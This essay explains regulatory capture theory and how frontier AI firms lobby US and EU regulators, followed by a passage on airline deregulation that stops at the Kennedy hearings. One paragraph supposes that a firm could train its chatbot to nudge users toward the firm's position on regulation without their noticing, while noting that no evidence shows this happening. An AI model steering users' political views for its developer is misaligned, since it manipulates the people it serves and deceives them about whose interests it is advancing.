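# How entrenched industry lobbies lost power, and what could check lobbying by frontier AI firms

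## What regulatory capture is and why industry lobbies usually last

Lobbying is the effort of firms, trade associations and other organised interests to influence what legislators and officials decide. Lobbyists meet politicians, draft amendments, testify at hearings, comment on proposed rules and raise money for campaigns. Most of this is legal, and some of it is useful to the officials being lobbied.

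Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules, or the way officials enforce them, come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Alan Altshuler recounts that political scientists were describing captured agencies in the 1950s. Two decades later, the Chicago economist George Stigler offered an explanation so general that capture began to look like the normal result of regulation.

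Entrenched industry lobbies do sometimes lose. US airlines, truckers and the Bell telephone monopoly all lost protections they had fought to keep. Electric holding companies and cigarette makers also lost, and China's leadership has broken powerful industrial interests by quite different means. These defeats matter now because frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example), have a large stake in how governments regulate AI. How far the earlier cases apply to AI depends on what regulatory capture is and why lobbies usually keep their power.

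### Telling capture from influence

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, by the intent and action of the industry itself. The last condition is the most important because it excludes cases where an industry profits from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits some firms.

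Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to provide three things: an account of the public interest that a critic could refute, evidence that policy moved away from it toward the industry, and evidence that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Most allegations lack the third. The classic evidence for capture is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the older the new railroad commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture.

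The evidence for some famous cases of capture is weaker than it first appears. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later writers took this as a favour to incumbent stations. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises a re-examination that found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too, so the broadcasters had no need to pressure anyone. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business, comes nearest among US cases to meeting the full standard, but even there Carpenter and Moss think the proof that the industry caused the policy "remains elusive". An article in ProMarket argues that there is no agreed metric for capture, and too few unbiased auditors to apply one.

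An industry can take part in policy without capturing the regulator. Reiss (2014) argues that a close relationship with industry can give an agency better information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, while an adversarial one has drawbacks. Whether a given case is capture depends on what the agency would have decided without the contact.

Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the value that capture destroys, are still large enough to make the regulation worth having, and strong when they are not. Weak capture calls for repair, while strong capture, which they suspect is rare, calls for abolition or for starting again with a new agency.

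Much advice predicts that firms will influence regulation without establishing how strong that influence would be. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) reasons from Olson and Stigler that large technology companies will shape any statute aimed at AI, and concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave the matter to general law. Capture is only one of Dickinson's reasons, but it justifies leaving AI to general law only if it would be strong, and predicting that firms will have influence does not show that it would be.

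### Protective and corrosive capture

In protective capture, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, an industry gains from rules that keep out rivals or hold up prices. Stigler had this kind in mind when he wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". He listed four favours that firms seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over entry, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. He expected every politically strong industry to want control over entry, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

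Stigler's example of why firms prefer such rules to money was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about 5 billion dollars a year. He reckoned that 2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. The quota was allotted to existing refiners, so they kept the whole benefit.

In corrosive capture, by contrast, an industry gains by weakening, delaying or preventing rules. It can take the form of weak enforcement, or of shifting authority to a friendlier regulator. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that blocked states from applying their own mortgage laws to federal thrifts and national banks. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture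 is now probably much more common than the other kind, since health, safety and environmental rules cut across industries and firms mostly want less of them. Richard Posner, a judge and an early critic of capture theory, argues in the same volume that the word "capture" has therefore lost its meaning, because firms that merely want lower compliance costs are not using regulation against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree that firms' aims have changed in this way, but they still call it capture.

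### Concentrated gains against diffuse costs

Democracies sometimes tolerate rules that cost the many more than they give the few. The standard explanation starts with Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable law is a collective good for the group that wants it, because every member benefits whether or not they helped pay for the campaign. In a large group, no one person's contribution makes a visible difference, so each rational, self-interested member leaves the campaign to others.

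Suppose a proposed rule would give each of five firms 200 million dollars and cost each of 100 million customers 15 dollars. The firms would gain 1 billion in total and the customers would lose 1.5 billion, leaving the country half a billion worse off. Suppose also that every million dollars either side spends on lobbying shifts the probability of the rule passing by one percentage point.

A firm that spends 1 million dollars on its own gains an expected 2 million, which is one per cent of 200 million, so the spending pays even if the other four firms contribute nothing. Customers as a group would save an expected 15 million for each million spent against the rule. But a single customer who gives one dollar shifts the odds by only a millionth of a percentage point and gets back an expected 0.00000015 dollars. The dollar would have to shift the odds by nearly seven percentage points to be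 worth giving. So the customers give nothing, even though together they have more to lose than the firms.

The firms do not organise perfectly either. Each extra million spent on lobbying presumably buys less influence than the one before. A firm acting alone stops once another million would raise their chance of success by less than half a percentage point, although the five together would gain from spending until another million raised it by only a tenth of a point. This is Olson's result for small groups, which act but do less than would suit them best. Where firms differ in size, the largest tends to pay a disproportionate share of the cost.

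In Olson's old but striking data, 153 of 421 trade associations in the US metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. Large groups do organise, usually by offering something that only members can get. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journal and its help in malpractice suits, and used the proceeds to lobby. But Olson (2008) observes in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his own theory, that in no major country do most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers. Business as a whole is also a large group and has the same trouble organising, so the advantage belongs to particular industries on questions that matter particularly to them.

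Stigler added the politician's side. Parties need votes and resources, and industries can supply both. Voters choose infrequently, and between whole packages of policy, so few learn what an oil quota costs them. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten organised enemies, while the people who benefit from the refusals are too scattered to form a coalition.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were fighting competition from trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railroads less) and where roads were good. Texas and Louisiana favored railroads more openly, allowing a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station but 7,000 if it served two or more. His similar test on occupational licensing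 gave weaker results, which he conceded were not robust.

The weak point in this work is the inference from a policy's effects to its purposes. Stigler held that one should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. But any regulation redistributes income, so, as the economist Roger Noll objected, a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. Olson's logic explains why an industry is likely to take part when officials write a rule, but one has to check the record to learn whether the industry got what it wanted.

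The same incentives help preserve a protective rule once it exists. In *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, Joskow and Noll (1981) reported that economists almost unanimously considered price and entry controls in several multi-firm industries wasteful, and asked why reform had met such stiff resistance. They answered that those who would gain from reform were dispersed while those who would lose were organised, and that nobody could say exactly who would lose how much, which let the losers frighten others. The more wasteful the rule, the worse the short-run disruption from removing it. The economist Gordon Tullock observed in *Achieving Deregulation* that such losers will fight unless somebody compensates them. In the United States, the filibuster, the two chambers of Congress and the presidential veto also protect any existing law, captured or not. Because organising takes a long time,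 Olson expected lobbies to accumulate in countries that have gone longest without upheaval.

### How much a politician will give

None of this means that an industry gets everything it asks for. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a model of how much it gets. A politician sets the price $p$ in a regulated industry so as to maximise political support

$$M(p, \pi(p)),$$

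where $\pi(p)$ is the industry's profit at that price. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers are also voters, so $M_p < 0$. Support rises with profit, because the industry rewards its friends, so $M_\pi > 0$. The price enters twice, directly and through profit, and the chain rule gives the condition for a maximum:

$$M_p + M_\pi\,\pi'(p) = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad M_\pi\,\pi'(p) = -M_p.$$

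The politician raises the price until the support gained from the industry's last bit of extra profit equals the support lost among consumers. Since $-M_p$ and $M_\pi$ are both positive, $\pi'(p)$ must be positive too, so raising the price further would still increase profit. A monopolist would keep raising the price until $\pi'(p) = 0$. The politician stops earlier, so the price ends up between the competitive and monopoly levels.

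A made-up example shows how a politician's balance between industry profit and consumer anger shifts. Suppose a unit costs 10 dollars to supply and buyers take $50 - p$ units at price $p$, so that profit is $(p-10)(50-p)$ and a monopolist would charge 30 dollars. The politician gains one unit of support per dollar of profit and loses $c$ units for every dollar the price is above cost. The price that maximizes support is then $30 - c/2$. With $c = 10$, it is 25 dollars. If consumers become twice as angry, so that $c = 20$, the price drops to 20 dollars and profit falls from 375 to 300 dollars. At $c = 40$, the price equals cost and the industry gets no protection.

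The parameter $c$ is a crude stand-in for salience, or how much attention the general public pays to an issue. In the model, an industry can therefore lose ground if voters start to notice, even if its money and organisation stay the same. Its defeats are usually partial. At $c = 20$, the firms have lost a fifth of their profit but still have a politician working partly for them. It is harder to say whether the model can explain the complete removal of controls in the years that followed, a question Peltzman (1989) returned to in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*.

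### The iron triangle and the need for information

Political scientists use "iron triangle" for a stable exchange between an agency, the industry it regulates and the congressional committee that oversees both. The committee writes the agency's statute and influences its budget. The agency makes decisions the industry can accept. The industry gives committee members campaign money and local support, and backs the agency when its budget or existence is questioned. Each party can hurt the other two by withdrawing, and outsiders have little reason to watch. James Q. Wilson called the politics of such programmes, whose benefits go to one small interest, "client politics", and Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* treats that term as a synonym for capture.

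An industry can get similar results without exchanging favours. Officials who regulate something complicated need data and expertise, and the regulated firms often have most of both. The firms decide what to hand over and how to frame it, so policy leans their way even when every official is honest. Dickinson cites this as a reason agencies that deal with emerging technologies turn to industry experts.

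This sort of dependence becomes capture only when firms deliberately exploit it to move policy. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose analysis Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that a rule tilted by industry information may still serve the public better than the realistic alternatives of banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Complexity does not always produce capture either. In American drug regulation, Moss and Carpenter point out, regulation itself generates enough information to overcome the problem.

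In a subtler form of capture, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators adopt the industry's view of the world and come to believe that advancing its agenda serves the public. This form is the hardest to prove, because the regulators are sincere and there may be no evidence of the industry's intent.

### When a lobby counts as dislodged

Lobbies lose votes all the time, and it would be easy to mistake a bad year for a fall from power. A lobby counts as dislodged if it passes three tests:

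1. It lost a policy that it had openly fought for.
2. The loss lasted at least a decade.
3. Its wider influence fell, so that it also got its way less often on other matters.

Open opposition matters because industries sometimes welcome a rule that looks like a defeat. The airlines and truckers clearly meet this criterion. Notice & Comment's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas* quotes the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who wrote in 1985 that these industries and their unions "fought as hard as they could" and lost. Why they lost is still in dispute. The ten-year requirement excludes reforms that the industry quietly reverses once attention moves on. Wider influence is the hardest to measure, so judgments about it will be rougher, but without this criterion Peltzman's partial defeats would all count as victories over the lobby.

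Even a lobby that passes all three tests may be a poor guide to the next one. The airline and telephone cases mostly removed protective rules, which differs from undoing corrosive capture. The firms that a protective rule shuts out each have a large stake in ending it. The rule also raises prices, and economists can estimate the increase by comparison with unregulated markets, as they did with air fares inside California. The remedy is largely repeal. Congress eventually abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, so the airlines could not recapture it.

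Corrosive capture offers reformers few of these advantages. The public suffers harm that a stronger rule would have prevented, but that harm is uncertain beforehand and spread across many people, and there may be no excluded rival with a business reason to complain. Joskow and Noll set environmental, health and safety rules apart from price and entry controls partly because a wholly unregulated market is not a practical alternative in many of the areas those rules cover, so the argument is about which rules to have and how strict to make them. Reformers who win that argument then have to write the rules, staff the agency and defend its budget every year, against an industry that can oppose them again at each step.

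## How frontier AI firms influence their regulators in the United States and Europe

Frontier AI firms are mostly lobbying over rules that governments have not finished writing, so corrosive capture is the likelier danger. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding safeguards were stalled in Congress in the month when AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump. The European Union has had binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and firms now lobby over what those rules cover and when they apply.

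Frontier AI firms exert much of their influence in private, so one of the fullest early accounts relies on interviews. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Their framework has 15 such mechanisms. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine.

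### Lobbyists and what they cost

Firms that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, on which issues, and which bodies they contacted, but not what they asked for. Lobbyists work through private meetings, dinners and briefings, and access is easy to get. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, among other issues, in the spring of 2026. They met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

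The table shows federal lobbying spending for April to June 2026, in millions of dollars, as counted by Axios and by the advocacy group Issue One in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | Issue One | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 6 | 5.99 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 5.3 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | about 3 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | nearly 2 |
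| Nvidia | 1.25 | not given |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two counts differ most for Alphabet, presumably because they add up its filings differently. For July to September, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's lobbying spending at 5.9 million dollars, again the most of any large technology firm. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about 7.5 million dollars, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about 6.1 million for the previous quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to 4.4 million, so the two sets of numbers cannot be combined into one series.

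Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Both still spend much less on lobbying than Amazon, which spent $17.89 million in all of 2025, according to the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

These sums are a poor measure of influence. They cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes child safety, and they leave out lobbying of state governments and EU institutions. They also leave out election money, which is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than 180 million dollars given by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to groups that hide their donors. The totals also do not show whether a firm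 lobbied for or against regulation, and some AI firms lobby for more oversight. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI, so a firm can support a rule in its own name while its association fights it.

### Setting the agenda and supplying the text

AI firms can influence how policymakers define the problem before anyone drafts a rule. They run workshops for policymakers on which harms matter, and they publish their own safety practices, which officials can then adopt as a template. In 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to its models' capabilities, and several firms made voluntary commitments to the White House. Some interviewees worried that announcements like these set the agenda for regulation. The firms also push for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules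 on the models, which moves the legal duty from the developer to its customers.

Companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else involved. A former congressional staffer compared debating them on these terms to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. Technical debate also shuts out civil society groups that have a stake in the question but no engineers. Still, Wei and colleagues point out that technical discussion can improve rules, and that a more moderate rule is sometimes better.

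At the same stage, company representatives regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China. They argue that AI leadership brings military and economic power, and that American rules slow American developers without binding Chinese ones, so each rule helps a rival. If officials accept this, they will treat a firm's compliance costs as harm to national security, and they have little means of checking how large that harm is.

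The argument is partly right. In *The Closing Window*, a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. But Barnett concludes that lasting restraint requires international verification, not that there should be no rules. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every rule. Halting training for a year might well forfeit a lead, but it is hard to see how a duty to report serious incidents would.

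Firms also do not apply the argument consistently. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents decisions like this as rewards for big spenders, but the order of events cannot establish that. Anthropic wants tight limits on chip exports, so AI companies were lobbying against each other on this question.

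Lobbyists also offer legislators ready-made text. According to the same newsletter article, companies typically spend their lobbying money on advising officials and drafting proposals. Issue One reports that Meta tried to insert language into the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, giving the industry immunity from legal claims over child safety and privacy. Whether Meta succeeded depends on the bill's final wording.

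### People, research and information

Companies hire people who know how the government works. Anthropic's in-house lobbyists include Mary Croghan, a former senior Republican staffer on a judiciary committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and the company pays outside firms with ties to each party. Bloomberg Government found that a former Google antitrust counsel runs one of the newer AI lobbying firms and a retired congressman runs another. Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

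A firm that hires a former official gains contacts and knowledge of procedure, but the prospect of being hired may matter more, since an official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend the industry. People whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 disagreed about how much this mattered in AI, though several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. Industry leaders also take on government roles. In 2026 the White House put the heads of Meta and Nvidia on its AI advisory council.

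Research funding influences regulators more slowly. Universities lack the computing power to study large models, so their researchers depend on companies for access and tend to work on questions that suit those companies. This can affect policy without anyone changing their mind. The former staffer said that firms can support people whose sincere views already "happen to line up with theirs". Those people then have more time, better posts and more invitations to testify than equally sincere critics.

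Firms also decide what outsiders learn about their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed less than it had about earlier models, although other developers were still publishing this information. Interviewees complained that companies were secretive about training data and publicised examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary. An official writing a testing requirement may have to ask the same firms which tests are feasible and what they cost.

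### Whether influence changed anything

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. They worried about how much influence industry had, and mainly feared weak rules or none. They also disagreed about the purpose of regulation, naming 14 goals, of which only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. This disagreement makes capture hard to diagnose, because Carpenter and Moss's standard first requires a defensible account of the public interest.

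Birhane, Angius and colleagues (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026) drew 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports. They looked for these patterns in 100 articles published between 2023 and 2025, around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were attempts to control the narrative, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", meaning violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

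The interviews and the articles have different limitations. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and they prompted interviewees with a list, so their counts measure which mechanisms of influence well-informed outsiders recognised. Birhane and colleagues can count only what journalists reported, which favours public slogans over private meetings. Their categories are also broad. They include executives' claims that regulation stifles innovation, which may be sincere and may be right about a particular rule, and aggressive readings of copyright law, which do not necessarily influence any regulator.

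Neither method can show that influence changed an outcome, because counting attempts does not show what officials would have done without them. Comparing what firms requested with what legislators enacted comes closer to showing this.

### From lobbying to law in the EU

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, general-purpose models became the hardest question in the negotiations. OpenAI had already told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* magazine reported in 2023. European interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing-power threshold for classifying a model as advanced. Companies also wanted the duties to fall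 on the businesses that deploy models.

The French start-up Mistral lobbied for an exemption through Cédric O, a co-founder who had been a senior French official. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the models with codes of conduct.

Negotiators settled the text that December, and firms got some of what they had asked for. The Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. Their developers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which a 2023 US executive order required firms to report. Developers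 of models above that threshold must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models against theft.

The firms won a separate, lighter regime, but the three governments failed to avoid binding duties. Even the concessions are hard to attribute to lobbying, because France had its own reasons to protect a national AI company and may have sided with Mistral without any persuasion.

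In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties took effect that August. Months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. High-risk duties due in August 2026 now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products move back 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

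The timing of the delay is consistent with successful lobbying. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. The Commission, however, said the technical standards firms needed in order to comply were not ready. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had suggested in 2024 that some companies could be deliberately slowing the standards bodies. If so, industry influence would help explain why the standards were late, but one person's suspicion is thin evidence. The delay also mostly helps companies that build or use AI for purposes such as hiring and lending, while frontier labs still have to meet the duties written for them.

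### Whether safety rules are a barrier to entry

Some critics have the opposite worry, that large labs want strict safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate panel that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Licensing is a direct form of the control over entry that Stigler described. Critics now make this charge mostly against Anthropic. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers see the company's campaign for guardrails as a disguised power grab. In the same article, James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, says a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

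The economics behind this are sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety rule cost every developer 20 million dollars a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with 20 billion dollars in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with 40 million.

The usual reply is that rules for frontier models do not affect start-ups, because a threshold based on computing power exempts anyone who trains smaller models, and that a company able to pay a billion dollars for a training run will not be stopped by another 20 million. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" at that scale. Only three of their interviews touched on firms using AI policy against competitors. One interviewee thought labs were not seeking such an advantage because they had not yet commercialised their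 products successfully, but that reason no longer holds. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations that firms use policy this way, because companies that oppose regulation are among those making them.

The reply has two weak points. First, Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 10, a level that takes $10^{26}$ operations to reach this year would take $10^{25}$ next year. To keep covering equally dangerous models, a government has to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction brings in smaller developers, for whom the cost of compliance is a real obstacle. Second, developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others have copied it. A rule that requires either would prevent developers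 of any size from publishing weights, whoever lobbied for it.

The former congressional staffer described a milder version in which a large company asks the state to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra and its competitors have to catch up. This seems the most plausible form of the charge against a lab that already spends heavily on safety. But the big labs back opposing sides in elections, with OpenAI-linked money spent against candidates whom Anthropic's side supports. If this motive fully explained their lobbying, they would have reason to lobby together, as the airlines did. The moat argument is more useful for examining particular clauses, such as those that decide who grants licences or writes standards, than for rejecting safety rules altogether.

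### What AI firms have that older lobbies lacked

Comparing regulated markets with unregulated ones exposed inflated air fares, but there is no easy equivalent for the risks of a new AI model, and the company that built the model knows most about what it can do. Drug regulators overcame a similar problem by requiring companies to submit trial results before a drug can be approved. AI companies still largely choose which tests to run and what to publish, although the EU rules have begun to change that.

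Governments are also customers, and a ministry that relies on a company's models for military or intelligence work has a reason to protect it from other parts of the state. The Bell telephone monopoly did military work too, so AI firms differ from it in this respect only in degree. The state can also use the relationship against the firm. Anthropic's lobbying in early 2026 covered its own dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that the movement of staff between AI firms and government could eventually reach the scale seen in the defence sector.

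Older industries had to buy advertising to reach the public, but AI companies can reach users directly through conversations with their chatbots, some of which are about politics. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory became about a fifth less confident in it after a short conversation with a chatbot, and the effect lasted at least two months. A firm could train its model to favour the firm's own position on regulation, and users would have trouble noticing. None of the evidence on AI lobbying described here shows a company doing this, but the possibility is new, and disclosure laws written for lobbyists and advertisements do not obviously cover it.

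AI companies also have more capital than most earlier lobbies, and it comes from a different source. The airlines' protected profits came from the rules they were defending, so repeal removed the money too. Investors fund frontier labs because they expect the technology to be profitable, and a lab that loses a fight over safety rules can usually afford the next one. This money has not prevented political scrutiny, however. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won both chambers of Congress that month were already promising to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

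## Research, hearings and reforming regulators: airlines and trucking

In February 1975 a small Senate subcommittee began asking why the US government kept air fares high. Although most airlines had fought the change, Congress voted in October 1978 to end the controls and close the agency that ran them. Trucking companies and their main union lost a similar fight in 1980.

### How the Civil Aeronautics Board worked

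The airlines had asked for the Civil Aeronautics Board. Michael Levine writes in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that a lawyer for their trade body, the Air Transport Association, drafted the 1938 law that created the Board. The law let the sixteen existing "trunk" airlines, which flew the long routes, keep their routes. Anyone who wanted a new route had to prove that the public needed the service, and the Board usually counted harm to the airline already flying there as a reason to refuse.

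John Barnum, a senior transport official at the time, writes in FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998) that World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to fly between New York and Los Angeles at low fares. The Board studied the application for six and a half years, then dismissed it because the record was stale. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, report that on 23 of the hundred busiest routes in 1958, a single airline had at least 90 per cent of the traffic. On another 57, two airlines together had at least that share.

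The Board also had to approve every fare. It tended to accept general increases and reject discounts. In the early 1970s it adopted a formula that estimated the industry's costs for a given distance, allowed a 12 per cent return on investment and assumed that planes flew 55 per cent full. Suppose a 100-seat flight cost 5,500 dollars, including that return. The formula would set the fare at 100 dollars, so that 55 passengers covered the cost. An airline able to fill 80 seats could have covered the same cost by charging about 69 dollars.

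High fares did not make the airlines rich, because the Board had no power to limit the number of flights. Suppose two airlines share 600 passengers a day at a fixed fare of 100 dollars, and each flies four 100-seat planes. Another flight costs 3,000 dollars, and passengers divide in proportion to flights. The first airline to add a fifth flight carries 333 people instead of 300 and takes in an extra 3,333 dollars, which is more than the flight costs. Its rival then adds a fifth flight for the same reason, and both are back at 300 passengers with higher costs. If the Board raises the fare to 120 dollars to restore their profits, a sixth flight becomes profitable too, and once both airlines add one, their planes are half empty. Economists called this the ratchet effect. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full, for the first time since regulation began.

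So the controls benefited others besides the airlines. Airline workers earned perhaps 10 to 15 per cent more under them, judging by how pay changed after they ended, though some economists think this estimate is too low. Manufacturers sold more aircraft. Business travellers got frequent flights, often with an empty seat beside them, while people who would have flown at lower fares stayed at home. Small towns supposedly got flights subsidised by busy routes, but Levine doubted this, because the Board had let trunk airlines drop almost any city since the mid-1960s and, after a few early withdrawals, they hardly ever did. United did keep serving Elko and Ely in Nevada, the home state of Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee.

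The airlines defended this system although it earned them little. Their managers did not know whether they could survive without it. Their route certificates helped them borrow, because lenders valued routes that nobody else could enter. Fares based on costs also let them pass pay rises on to passengers. The unions feared lower pay and non-union competitors. Opponents of reform also said that airlines under pressure to cut costs would skimp on maintenance, which Barnum found the hardest argument to answer.

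### The research that reformers could use

The case against the Board was about 25 years old when a politician first took it up. An essay from the Hoover Institution traces it to the economist Lucile Keyes, who argued in 1949 that keeping new airlines out was a mistake. In 1962 Richard Caves of Harvard showed that airlines were not a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Neither work had much effect at the time.

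The most useful evidence came from flights within a single state, which the Board could not regulate. California was big enough to have airlines of its own. In 1965 Levine compared fares in the *Yale Law Journal*. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew passengers from Los Angeles to San Francisco for $11.43. The lowest fare from Boston to Washington, a route 59 miles longer flown with the same type of turboprop, was $24.65.

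Levine thought Los Angeles to San Francisco was the busiest air route in the world largely because competition had kept fares low and flights frequent, though a sceptic could answer that fares were low because a busy route is cheap to serve. Between 1960 and 1965, planes on California's unregulated routes flew more than 71 per cent full, at least 15 points above the trunk airlines' average. In 1972 the economist Theodore Keeler modelled what an efficient airline's service would cost. His estimates came within about 3 per cent of actual fares on unregulated routes, but regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 per cent above his estimates. The economist William Jordan had made a similar comparison in 1970, and his *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975) also put the excess at up to 50 to 100 per cent.

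By 1976 the argument could be made more simply, without a model. A Californian could fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco for $22.50, while someone who bought a ticket outside the state for the same flight paid the Board's fare of $44. The route, weather and aircraft were identical, so only the regulation could explain the difference.

In 1974 George Douglas and James C. Miller III showed that the airlines had competed away their protected profits by flying more often. This undercut the argument that regulation at least kept the industry healthy. By then the Board had turned to cruder forms of protection, approving agreements between airlines to limit the seats they offered on a route and no longer granting new routes. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation* (2015), argues that measures like these made the protection obvious to the public without delivering the profits.

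### Kennedy's hearings and the Board's own doubts

Edward Kennedy became chairman of a subcommittee on administrative procedure that had no staff and no agenda. He asked Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, to suggest what it should work on. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Stephen Breyer* (2009), Breyer said he drew up five or six options and favoured airlines. Deregulating trucking would have saved consumers more, but the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, would have opposed it, and voters found airlines more interesting. Kennedy had also noticed that Jimmy Carter, then a state governor, was getting a good response to his speeches about too much government.

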